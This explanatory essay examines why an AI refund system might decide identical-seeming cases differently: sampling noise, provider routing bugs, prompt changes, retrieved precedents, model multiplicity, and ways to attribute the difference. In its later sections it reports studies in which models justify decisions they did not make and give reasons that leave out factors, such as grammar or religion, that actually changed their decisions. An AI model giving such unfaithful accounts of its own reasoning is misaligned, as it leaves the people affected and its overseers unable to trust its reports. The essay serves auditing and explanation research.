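If the refund system samples its answers, rounding is probably a minor cause. Lowering B's chance of approval from 60% to 58% changes the decision for only two draws in every 100. At temperature zero, a shift of the same size reverses the answer if it changes which token is most likely, and otherwise has no effect. Rounding is a likely reason the models that answered the appeals-court disputes at temperature zero contradicted themselves so often, but customers of a commercial service can't see the servers, so they can't rule out other causes.

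### Model versions and misrouted requests

The system may also have used different models for A and B. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that cloud providers may introduce a new version behind an unchanged model name. If the system decided A on Monday and B on Thursday, and the provider updated the model in between, both case files could still name the same model. This can also happen with two requests on the same day, because providers often release a change to a small share of traffic first.

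Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which requests for the same model got different treatment. On 5 August 2025, the company's systems began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. The error initially affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted and got a degraded response.

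The errors affected some users more than others. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Misrouting also varied with where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. If a refund system had been running on the affected servers, B's customer might have asked for a second look and had the same faulty server confirm the refusal. This would have looked to the retailer like independent support for the decision.

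A second bug in the same weeks could have changed even a clear decision. Anthropic used a shortcut to find the most probable next tokens quickly, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results, only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. It could even drop the most probable token. If a model gives "approve" a 98% chance and "refuse" 2%, rounding would almost never reverse the decision, but dropping "approve" would leave only "refuse". Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected one small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and suspected that it had affected two others.

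The company took weeks to find these faults. Some users complained while many others saw normal performance, and the early reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback. The company's regular tests missed the problem, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The token-selection bug behaved differently when engineers switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A retailer would have had even less evidence, because it would have seen only the answers.

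The postmortem shows that a provider can treat two identical requests differently for weeks without knowing it. It concerns the quality of responses in general, though, and does not show that anyone was refused a refund or anything similar as a result.

### What the software adds to the prompt

The retailer's software may also have put different instructions, retrieved documents or stored memory of earlier exchanges into the two prompts. The model would then be deciding different cases, even if the customers had written identical messages. Few organisations would think to include the software's instructions in a case file.

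Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how such differences arose in March and April 2026. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it respond faster, and restored the higher setting on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it on every later turn of that session, so the model no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, and removed it four days later after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance on one test.

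Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. The changes also passed the company's reviews and tests. None affected customers who used Anthropic's models directly through its programming interface, as many businesses do. But a retailer's own software also has instructions, settings and memory, and its developers could make the same mistakes. If the software had deleted the model's earlier reasoning for B because B's customer took two hours to answer a question, the case file would show at most a pause in the conversation.

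### Past decisions as a hidden cause

A retailer worried about inconsistent decisions might have the software look up similar past requests and show them to the model. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such precedents affect a model's decisions. The experiment separately varied the facts of each past request and the decision recorded for it.

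The case author condensed nine public policies, including refund rules for the game store Steam, Apple's warranty and US tax-penalty relief, into five or six criteria each, then wrote 310 borderline requests. The main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, decided each request four times without precedents. The experiment used the 65 requests that the model approved one to three times. For each of these, the case author wrote six near-copies with one to five details changed. The case author judged that, under the policy, three of the six should be approved and three refused.

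The model then saw each request next to one of the two sets of three precedents. The software marked all three as approved, marked all three as refused, or showed no decisions. The request itself and the policy never changed, and the instruction was always to decide by applying the criteria to the facts. With six runs for each combination, DeepSeek approved the following percentages of requests:

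| Decision shown for the precedents | Precedents' facts support approval | Precedents' facts support refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Refused | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Without any precedents, it approved 55.1%. Changing the recorded decisions from refused to approved raised the approval rate by an average of 41.7 percentage points over the two columns (95% confidence interval 31.3 to 52.0). But when the precedents had no recorded decisions, the approval rate was 26.2 points lower if their facts supported approval than if their facts supported refusal (interval 12.8 to 40.0).

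One of the Steam requests illustrates the first effect. A customer had bought a cooperative game nine days earlier and played it for three hours when an update removed the cooperative mode. The policy guarantees a refund only within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to the reviewer's discretion. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved this request in one of six runs. It approved none of six when given three refusable precedents marked as refused, and all six when the same precedents were marked as approved. In one of those approvals, its stated reason mentioned "similar past cases", so a reader could tell that precedents played a part, but not that three recorded decisions had reversed the outcome.

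It is less obvious why precedents that deserve approval should hurt a request. The model may be comparing the request with them. The approvable near-copies of the Steam request all had between 40 minutes and an hour and a half of play, and next to them, three hours can look excessive. This request can't demonstrate the effect, though, because DeepSeek almost never approved it even without those precedents. If the comparison only helped the model find what a request really lacks, the effect should appear mostly on requests that deserve refusal. Three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policies alone and agreed on a decision for 39. The effect was nearly the same on the requests they would approve (−24.6 points) as on those they would refuse (−23.3 points). So on requests that people thought deserved approval, the approvable precedents pushed the model away from the human answer.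 Yao and colleagues could not determine whether the model was reading too much into what the request lacked or judging more strictly after seeing strong cases.

The most relevant figures for the retailer may be those where the recorded decisions were correct. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests shown next to precedents that had been rightly approved, and 28.7% of those shown next to precedents that had been rightly refused. If A and B were identical close calls and the software happened to retrieve the first kind for A and the second for B, A's chance of approval would be 15 points higher. The two effects partly cancel in an accurate archive. If the recorded decisions are all wrong, the effects add up and the gap grows to 68 points (73.6% against 5.6%). Correct precedents also lowered approval compared with no precedents, by 11 points for the approved set and 26 for the refused set, so a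 request could fare worse merely because the lookup found something.

Other models behaved similarly. Repeating the whole experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave effects of +32.7 points for recorded decisions and −21.0 for facts. On 34 requests under six invented policies, switching the recorded decisions raised approval by 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. In a separate comparison, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points. However, reasoning also made it approve far fewer requests to begin with, which may account for some of the reduction.

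Running a request several times may not reveal that the decision was a close call. The researchers chose the 65 requests because they were borderline for DeepSeek, and without precedents Luna gave the same decision in all six runs on 45 of them. Switching the decisions recorded in the precedents still moved Luna's approval rate on those 45 by 27.2 points. If the retailer reran B's request six times without the original precedents and got six refusals, it might conclude that the refusal was never in doubt, even though a different set of retrieved cases could have reversed it.

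The size of the effect depended heavily on how closely the precedents resembled the request. In a further experiment, DeepSeek sometimes saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Switching the recorded decisions in those precedents raised approval by 9.0 points, with an interval that reached down to zero, compared with 42.7 points for near-copies of the request itself. The effect of the facts changed less, from −29.0 points to −22.3. On cases that were mostly not close calls, again with another request's precedents, switching the recorded decisions changed approval by about 4 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

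A retailer that sells thousands of identical headphones probably has many near-copies in its archive, so the larger effect seems more relevant to A and B than to cases such as unusual insurance claims. But Yao and colleagues wrote the near-copies themselves and gave all three precedents the same recorded decision. No one has yet measured the effect of the mixed set that a search of a real archive would return.

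Wrong decisions in the archive could spread this way. In a test with a searchable archive, Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions. This shifted DeepSeek's new decisions towards the false ones by about 18 points when the errors were random, and by 40 points when they were concentrated in the cases that the search ranked highest. To reduce the shift, they had a model decide each retrieved case afresh before showing it. This removed most of the shift by one measure, but it missed the target they had set in advance, partly because the checking model also made mistakes.

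The retailer would have added the precedents to make its decisions more consistent, and they may do so on average. In a close call, however, they add another cause of difference that the case file doesn't show. They can also let a chance result affect later cases. If the system refuses B's request by chance and the software stores the refusal as a precedent, that precedent may make approval less likely for the next customer with the same headphones and fault.

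### Parsing, tools and live data

The model only produces text, which other software turns into a decision. This software may require a fixed format, retry after an invalid answer, apply safety filters, or switch to another procedure after a timeout. Any of these steps can lead to different outcomes for A and B. Suppose the rough English in B's message leads the model to write a longer analysis, which reaches the maximum length before the model gets to its decision. The software finds no valid answer and refuses the refund by default, even though the model may have been about to approve it. The retailer's records would show an ordinary refusal unless someone had kept the model's unfinished answer.

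In this example, the rough English would be a cause of the refusal, and it would have no counterpart in A's history. But the refusal came from a length limit and a default that someone chose when building the system, so it would be a mistake to call the model prejudiced against rough English. Raising the limit would fix the problem, while retraining the model to judge such messages more generously might not.

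Tools can return different answers because the world has changed between two requests. Hydari and Iqbal list databases, web pages, files, outside services and the clock among the sources of such changes. A return period might expire at midnight while B's request is waiting in a queue. Or the order database might not yet have copied B's purchase from the shop's tills, so the lookup finds no purchase. By the time B's customer complains, the record has arrived and the case file shows a valid purchase for both customers. The complaints officer has no reason to suspect that the model received different information.

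The layers also affect one another, because an agent works in rounds. In Hydari and Iqbal's description, the model's output becomes an action, the action produces an observation, and the observation becomes part of the model's input in the next round. A trivial early difference can therefore grow. Server load might tip a near-tie between two words in a search query, the altered query might retrieve different precedents, and those precedents might turn an approval into a refusal. The server load and the precedents would both be causes of B's refusal that A's history lacks, so the retailer couldn't decide which to report from Lipton's condition alone. The precedents seem more useful to report, because the retailer can inspect them and they might be affecting other customers too.

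Hydari and Iqbal also give the example of a database query that selects only active records on one run and both active and pending records on another. In the refund system, a model that writes its own queries might retrieve all of a customer's earlier refunds on one run and only the unresolved ones on the next. B's earlier refund appears in the case file either way, but it could have influenced the decision only if the query returned it.

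## When the files differ, which difference changed the decision?

Suppose the retailer has ruled out hidden differences of this kind, leaving only B's rougher English and B's earlier refund. To find out which one changed the decision, an investigator can use a swap test, replacing one element of a case with the matching element from the other and running the decision again. If the system refuses A's request when B's earlier refund is added to A's file, the refund is enough to change the decision without the rougher English.

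To keep chance out of the example, assume that a fixed scoring model decides the requests. It always gives the same request the same score between 0 and 1, and the software approves every request that scores above a cut-off. These are invented scores for the four possible versions:

| Version | Wording | Earlier refund | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as it is | Fluent | No | 0.70 |
| A with B's wording | Rough | No | 0.60 |
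| A with B's earlier refund | Fluent | Yes | 0.50 |
| B as it is | Rough | Yes | 0.20 |

A with both of B's elements should also score 0.20, which the investigator can check by running that version. If it scored 0.35, something else in B's request that the investigator had missed would be lowering the score.

Swapping B's wording into A lowers the score by 0.10, and swapping in the earlier refund lowers it by 0.20. Together these account for only 0.30 of the 0.50 gap. In the other direction, swapping A's wording into B raises the score by 0.30, and swapping in A's clean refund history raises it by 0.40, for a total of 0.70. Neither total matches the gap because each difference lowers the score more when the other is present. Rough English lowers it by 0.10 without an earlier refund and by 0.30 with one.

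### Dividing the gap

Software that divides an output among its inputs often uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It averages the effect of each difference over every order in which an investigator could swap the differences in. Here there are only two orders. If wording goes first, it lowers A's score from 0.70 to 0.60, and the earlier refund then lowers it to 0.20. If the earlier refund goes first, it lowers the score to 0.50, and wording then lowers it to 0.20. The averages are

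wording: (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20

earlier refund: (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30

These shares always add up to the whole gap, because every order starts at A and ends at B. The rule splits the 0.20 that comes from the combination equally between the two differences, which is a reasonable convention but not a fact about the model. A second scoring model, in which rough English always lowers the score by 0.20 and an earlier refund always lowers it by 0.30, would give A and B the same scores and the same Shapley shares. But it would score B with A's wording at 0.40 instead of 0.50, so with a cut-off of 0.45 the second model would refuse the rewritten request and the first would approve it.

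Each extra difference doubles the number of versions to score. Ten differences need 1,024 versions and twenty need more than a million, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

The explanation also depends on its starting point. SHAP, one of the most popular tools for this, normally starts from the model's average output instead of a particular case. Främling points out that a perfectly average case might then get zero for every feature, which he calls a null explanation. To explain why the model refused B rather than A, the retailer has to start from A.

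### The reason depends on the cut-off

The Shapley shares divide the score, but B's customer received a decision. Three different cut-offs would all approve A and refuse B, for different reasons:

| Cut-off | What the model refuses | Would fluent wording alone have got B approved? | Would a clean refund history alone have got B approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Rough English together with an earlier refund | Yes | Yes |
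| 0.55 | Any earlier refund | No | Yes |
| 0.65 | Rough English or an earlier refund | No | No |

At 0.55, the earlier refund alone accounts for the different outcomes. Rough English lowered B's score, but B would have been refused without it, and A would have been approved even with it. Rough English therefore doesn't meet Lipton's condition.

At 0.65, either change alone would have got A refused, but B would still have been refused if only one had been repaired. An investigator who tested only those single repairs to B would see no effect from fluent English or a clean refund history, and might conclude that neither mattered. Swapping B's English and refund history into A one at a time shows that each was enough for a refusal, so a swap test has to run in both directions.

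The retailer should give B's customer a different explanation at each cut-off. At 0.40, rewriting the message would have been enough to change the decision. At 0.55, rewriting it would have made no difference, and the accurate reason is the earlier refund. At 0.65, the retailer should say that there were two grounds and that either was sufficient. Telling the customer that the earlier refund accounted for 60% of the difference and the wording for 40% would not convey this, because those percentages are the same at all three cut-offs.

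Applying the Shapley rule to the decision instead of the score doesn't solve the problem. At 0.55, it correctly gives all the credit to the earlier refund. But it splits the credit equally between the two differences at both 0.40 and 0.65, even though either repair would have been enough at 0.40 and both were needed at 0.65.

A language model that samples its answers has no cut-off of this kind. If the four scores were its chances of approval, the Shapley shares would be a fair summary of what lowered B's chances, but the shares would be harder to measure. The true effect of wording on A would be 10 percentage points, and an estimate from 100 runs of each version would have a standard error of about 7 points.

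### Methods for comparing two cases

Anyone can read the rule off a table of four scores, but the retailer would need a procedure for dozens of fields. The two-case definition by Geibinger and colleagues provides one, if someone can write the decision rule as a logical formula. At 0.55, it gives the shortest possible answer, which is that B had an earlier refund and A did not. At 0.65, the answer needs two facts about A, fluent English and no earlier refund, because the approval depended on both. It needs only one fact about B, either the earlier refund or the rough English. The definition ranks those two options equally, so a program that returned a single answer could mention the earlier refund and leave out the rough English.

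Geibinger and colleagues also define a minimal separator, the shortest statement that follows from one description and contradicts another. If the definition is applied only to the descriptions of A and B, any single difference would qualify, including the order number, because the statement doesn't have to determine the outcome. If it is applied to the rules for refusal and approval, the separator is just the refusal rule in its shortest form. So the two-case definition fits the customer's question better.

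This approach probably won't be practical for large systems soon, because finding the shortest answer belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists generally believe to be harder than NP-complete ones. Geibinger and colleagues wrote programs for three related definitions but not for the two-case one. They tested the programs on small decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions, with four to seven facts per case. In one example, the program explained why a tree classified an iris as versicolor and not virginica. The contrast was a petal width of at most 1.65 cm, and the shared context was a petal length between 2.45 and 4.75 cm.

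Främling's method doesn't need the decision rule, only the ability to run the model. It varies one field of a case, holds the others fixed, and records the lowest and highest scores. The field's importance is the width of this range as a share of the full scale. Its utility is the position of the case's actual score within the range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. To compare B with A, the method uses A's utility as the reference:

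influence = importance for B × (utility for B − utility for A)

If wording can only be fluent or rough, B's score ranges from 0.20 to 0.50, so the importance of wording is 0.30. B is at the bottom of its range and A is at the top of A's, which gives 0.30 × (0 − 1) = −0.30. The same calculation for the earlier refund gives −0.40. These figures match in size the effects of swapping each feature in B's file, so they also add up to more than the gap between the two scores. With B as the reference for A, the figures would be 0.10 for wording and 0.20 for the refund. The retailer would have to state which case it used as the reference, or two accurate reports could appear to contradict each other.

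A correct contrast may still be useless as advice. *Reason to explain* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2023) gives an invented dialogue in which a rejected loan applicant learns of two ways to get approved: pay off a car lease, or be ten years older. The applicant can't act on the second, but asks about it and discovers that the model rejects everyone with this profile aged 35 or under, which could be a sign of bias. The paper's software lets users impose conditions on the answers, such as a minimum loan or a fixed age. B's customer can't erase the earlier refund, so the retailer could require the refund history to stay fixed. No change would then get B approved at a cut-off of 0.55 or 0.65.

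*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes the newer version, which can handle several cases and models in one query. But it works directly only on decision trees. For any other kind of model, someone first has to train a tree to imitate the model's decisions, and the answers are only as reliable as the imitation. This version also works only on tables of data, not on free text such as a customer's message.

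### When a swap changes too much or too little

The retailer's database might record B's earlier refund in three places: a count of refunds, a total amount and a flag on the account. Changing only the count to zero would create an impossible customer, with no refunds but £80 refunded. The model's score for that customer may be a poor guide to how it treats real people. Främling warns about such impossible inputs and notes that the same problem affects kernel-SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, and LIME, another popular explanation tool.

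Overlapping fields can also hide an effect, because each may seem unimportant even when the group matters a lot. Främling deals with this by varying related fields together. In one example, he groups the 80 features that describe each house in a data set into concepts such as "garage" and "basement". He then compares a house with a predicted price of $740,222 with one at $568,000, and the more expensive house's basement comes out about 14% better. He concedes that one might ask what 14% means for a basement. Grouping makes sense for the refund fields, but someone has to choose the groups, and that choice affects how much of the difference is attributed to each one.

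Free text is harder to test because no field contains a message's fluency. Someone has to rewrite the message, which also changes its length, tone and emphasis, and may lose a detail about the fault. Rewording alone can shift the result, as in Priest's audit, so a single fluent version of B's message can't show whether fluency mattered. The investigator would have to compare the average results for many fluent and many rough versions. Even then, the comparison would measure the effect of rough English on a request with B's facts, not the effect of the particular sentences B's customer wrote.

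Finally, swapping fields can only find differences recorded as fields. Suppose the database has a yes-or-no field for earlier refunds, but the model also received a note saying that B's first parcel never arrived. Swapping the field would leave the note in place, so the test would change only part of the model's information about the refund. If the cause lay outside the file, as with the retrieved precedents, the investigator would have to swap logged components of the system instead.

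### Equally accurate models can disagree about one person

A swap test can show that an earlier refund lowers B's score from 0.60 to 0.20, but not why the model penalises the refund so heavily. The size of the penalty may be partly due to chance during training.

Suppose the retailer trained its scoring model on past requests. Training usually starts from random numbers and processes the examples in a random order, both determined by a seed. The resulting model also depends on which past requests were in the sample. Another seed or sample might have produced a model that is equally accurate overall but approves B. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is so common because, as long as a model makes some errors, another model can in principle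 make as many errors about different people.

The seed appears in neither case file. The same model decided both cases, so by Lipton's condition the seed can't itself explain why the system refused B rather than A. But it can explain why the earlier refund counted for so much. Running B again wouldn't reveal the seed's effect, because a fixed model would refuse B every time, even though a model trained with a different seed might always approve it.

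*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures that researchers still use. Both compare a baseline model with its competing models, which are those whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction differs from the baseline under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the organisation switched to a single competing model.

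In one small example, four models classify 100 cases, and each misclassifies a different quarter of them, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two models disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. But on every case at least one model disagrees with the baseline, so the ambiguity is 100%.

With yes-or-no predictions, two models can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong. This gives a limit:

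discrepancy ≤ 2 × baseline error rate + ε

If the retailer's model were wrong about 5% of requests and the competing models were at most one percentage point worse, switching to any one of them could change at most 11% of decisions. Ambiguity can exceed this limit because different models may change different people's decisions.

Marx and colleagues applied the measures to simple models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, using data on people scored by COMPAS, a US risk-assessment tool. Among models within one percentage point of the best accuracy, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. Across eight data sets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the data on violent offences, the predictions for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people depended on the choice of model.

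Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often models disagree about a particular person when the same procedure trains them on different random samples of the data. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two such models agree. If B₁ of B models predict one outcome and B₀ predict the other, it is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

For a large number of models, self-consistency is one minus the flip probability 2p(1 − p), where p is now the share of models, rather than runs, that approve the person. It ranges from 1, when all the models agree, to about 0.5, when they split evenly. With 101 models trained on the COMPAS data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people it was effectively 0.5, so whichever model got trained was about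 equally likely to predict either outcome for them. On another standard data set, most people scored above 0.9.

These older results come from small data sets and from models much simpler than those that read refund requests. Recent work suggests that the problem varies a great deal. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied more than 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where a tool called RisCanvi has supported decisions about prisoners since 2009. They found that many similarly accurate models with different internal weights could still agree about most individuals, with much more agreement than in the theoretical worst case. They required risk scores to rise with adverse indicators and fall with rehabilitation, which may have excluded some of the more unusual models.

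The number of equally good models isn't a reliable guide to how much they disagree about individuals. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), neural networks that differ only in the order of their training examples, or in which parts training randomly switches off, tend to agree about individuals even when there are many such networks. For language models, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that individual predictions vary significantly when only the random seed changes during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task.

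To detect people like B, Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest retraining a model several times and reporting how much the resulting models' decisions about each person conflict. They consider this simple method good enough in practice, but an earlier comparison by Marx and colleagues suggests some caution. On the COMPAS data, they found an ambiguity of 10% when they varied only a few training settings, while a systematic search found the 44%. Retraining estimates whether the retailer would probably have refused B with another model of the kind it normally builds, which seems more relevant to a claim that the refusal was an accident. The search shows whether any equally accurate model of that type would have approved B, however unlikely the retailer was to build it. That seems more relevant to a claim that the retailer had no alternative.

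*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a newer measure, local discrepancy, that suits complaints about similar cases. It measures how often competing models' predictions for slightly altered versions of a case conflict with a reference model's prediction for the original. A high value for B would mean that a slightly different request and a different choice of model could together easily have led to another outcome.

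A retailer that buys access to a language model can't retrain it from scratch. But it could send B's request to other models, or try other wordings of its own instructions, after checking that these alternatives do equally well on past requests.

### What a faithful explanation leaves unjustified

The retailer could reply that other models are irrelevant because it deployed only one, that model refused B, and a swap test can show which differences produced the refusal. This seems right as an account of the decision. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) likewise requires that explanations differ when two models make similar predictions but give features different importance. An explanation averaged over all the models the retailer might have trained could fail to describe the one that refused B.

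However, a true account of how the model reached a refusal doesn't show that the refusal was justified. Suppose the retailer trains ten equally accurate models, and six refuse B because of the earlier refund while four approve. If the retailer uses one of the six, it can truthfully tell B that the model refused the request because of the earlier refund. But the model's accuracy doesn't show that the request should be refused for that reason, because four equally accurate models would approve it. Marx and colleagues similarly accept that each explanation helps people understand how its own model works, but they want evidence of conflicting predictions as a safeguard against unwarranted rationalisation. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for the same situation in lending, where one model denies a loan that an equally accurate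 one would approve.

The retailer might be able to justify the refusal without relying on the model's accuracy. If its written policy is to refuse any customer with an earlier refund, the refusal follows from the policy, and it matters little that four models would have given that refund no weight. If the policy doesn't cover earlier refunds, the retailer can cite only the model's training.

It could also treat disagreement between models as a reason not to rely on any one of them. Cooper and colleagues have their system abstain when self-consistency is too low, which would leave the case to a person or some other process. The models tend to be wrong more often on the cases it sets aside. On a data set about incomes, the error rate for those cases was close to 40%, against 17% overall for single models. But with a threshold of 0.75, the simplest version would abstain on almost half of the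 COMPAS cases. At a similar rate, staff would have to read almost half of the refund requests. Leaving the decision to a person also may not remove the model's influence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on multiplicity generally doesn't test whether differences between models affect the decisions people finally make.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk level that any of the similarly accurate models assigns. The equivalent for refunds would be to approve a request if any of the ten models approves it. B would then get the money, and the retailer would no longer have to defend a refusal that depended on the choice of model. But the retailer would also pay more refunds it should have refused, and the number would depend on how many models it trained, because each additional model can only add approvals.

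## Can the system say why it decided as it did?

A swap test needs many runs, and someone has to guess which differences are worth testing. Reading the model's own reasons would be quicker. A language model can give reasons before its decision, alongside it, or when asked afterward, and the timing affects how much those reasons can reveal.

If the refund system writes a chain of thought before deciding, that reasoning can be a cause of the refusal. But a justification written after the word "refuse" can't have affected the decision, because the model generates it from text that already contains that word.

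Suppose instead that B's customer complains a week later, and a complaints officer asks the model why it refused. The model computes a new answer from whatever text the officer supplies. The activations from the original decision are gone unless someone saved them. If the officer gives the same version of the model the complete original text, including any retrieved documents and the chain of thought, it will compute nearly the same activations again as it answers. But if the officer pastes in only the case file and the word "refused", the model can only suggest why someone might refuse such a request. If the decision was close and a random draw settled it, even the complete text doesn't contain that draw.

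### Asking afterwards

Models will readily justify decisions they did not make. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models scenarios in hiring, medicine, credit and law with the decision already stated, and asked them only to explain it. Veldanda then asked the same models to justify the opposite decision in the same scenarios, and they did so in every case except four technical failures. A model's fluent explanation for refusing B is therefore weak evidence of why it refused.

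People do something similar. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes experiments by Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose a face, the experimenters secretly switched it for another, and the participants then had to explain their choice. Many didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen.

A model might still have some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks, which researchers call privileged access. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for it by editing prompts and measuring what changed. In one case, a model misstated what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. They then trained two small models on the results of many such experiments,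 some on the model itself and some on the other model. After the same training, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. These explanations helped weak models predict the effect of an edit but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong. The refund system would be making this kind of confident, specific claim if it told B's customer that a photo of the fault would have led to approval. The retailer can check the claim by running the request with a photo attached.

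*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines earlier experiments that seemed to show models monitoring their own internal states. In some, models had predicted labels calculated from their own activations, but simple classifiers that received only the input text performed equally well. In another, models had detected when experimenters altered their activations, but Singh and colleagues found that four open models often reported such tampering when the prompt was unusual and nothing had been altered. They conclude that the evidence for such monitoring is insufficient. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on privileged access as mixed.

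*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. It cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict other models'. The retailer would therefore do better to run B's request 20 times than to ask the refund system whether B was a close call.

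### Factors that the stated reasons leave out

Reasoning written before a decision is more likely to have helped cause it than an explanation written afterward, but it can leave out other causes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic search for factors that affect decisions but aren't mentioned in the reasoning. The paper calls such a factor an "unverbalized bias", where "bias" means only a systematic shift in decisions, whether or not the shift is unfair.

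Their definition relies on matched pairs, in which one version of a case promotes the factor and the other removes or reverses it. Some pairs get different decisions. The factor is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

- Significantly more of these flips go in one direction than in the other.
- The model cites the factor as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped pairs.

Paraphrasing the factor or saying it is irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating a detail from the application does not.

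The search begins by sorting the cases into groups and showing 30 of them to a language model, which proposes factors that might influence a decision. This model isn't shown the decisions, so it can't tailor its proposals to them. Another model writes the two versions of each case, and a third discards factors whose versions also differ in other ways, which eliminated 42% of the candidates. The model under study then decides both versions. Factors that it cites too often are dropped, and the remaining factors are tested on more cases until the result is clear or the cases run out.

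Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, with 766 to 2,500 pairs per factor. They found 52 unverbalized biases, which shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. Every model had at least one. Three of the loan examples show what such an omission looks like:

| What differed | Model | Reason given for rejection | Reason given for approval | Average effect |
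|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence on religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | The debt ratio was an insurmountable concern | Creditworthiness outweighed the debt ratio | 3.7 points |
| Grammatical errors | Gemma 3 12B | The credit score was too low | The loan was small and the applicant had few debts | 3.5 points |
| Casual or formal wording | Gemma 3 27B | A loan for a holiday was a red flag | Financial strength outweighed that concern | 4.4 points |

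In the religion pair, the applicant had the same debts and income in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4 described the debt-to-income ratio differently in each response, in a way that fitted its decision, and did not cite religion in either. Across 2,500 pairs, it approved applicants with a minority religion more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

The pair that differs in grammar is the closest to B. The applicant was a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 who wanted $3,064 for legal expenses. Gemma noted the low score in both responses, but rejected the version with errors and approved the one in flawless English. It cited the applicant's English in about 1% of the cases where the decision flipped. A complaints officer who read only the rejection would find a sensible reason in it and have no cause to suspect that grammar had affected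 the decision.

The matched pairs sometimes differ in more than the feature being tested. In the published extracts of the holiday loan, the formal version calls the holiday "much-needed" and mentions the applicant's family, while the casual version talks about relaxing and having a great time. These details might explain some of the effect attributed to formality. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour certain applicants, though, the search detected 85% of the planted biases.

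The search can also miss a factor that a model mentions but misdescribes. In loan cases, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and dismissed it as irrelevant. The search counts this as citing the factor, so the background would not appear among the 52 even if it changed the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) considers an explanation faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another.

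### From a thousand pairs to one customer

Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test to decide whether a factor matters. Suppose the retailer takes 1,000 past requests, prepares a fluent and a rough version of each, and has the system decide every version once. In 910 pairs the two decisions match. In 60 pairs the system approves only the fluent version, and in 30 it approves only the rough one. The test ignores the matching pairs and measures how surprising a split of 60 to 30 would be if flips in both directions were equally likely:

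(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large in about 2 of 1,000 such experiments (p ≈ 0.002). The retailer can be fairly confident that fluent wording raises the approval rate, by an average of 3 percentage points.

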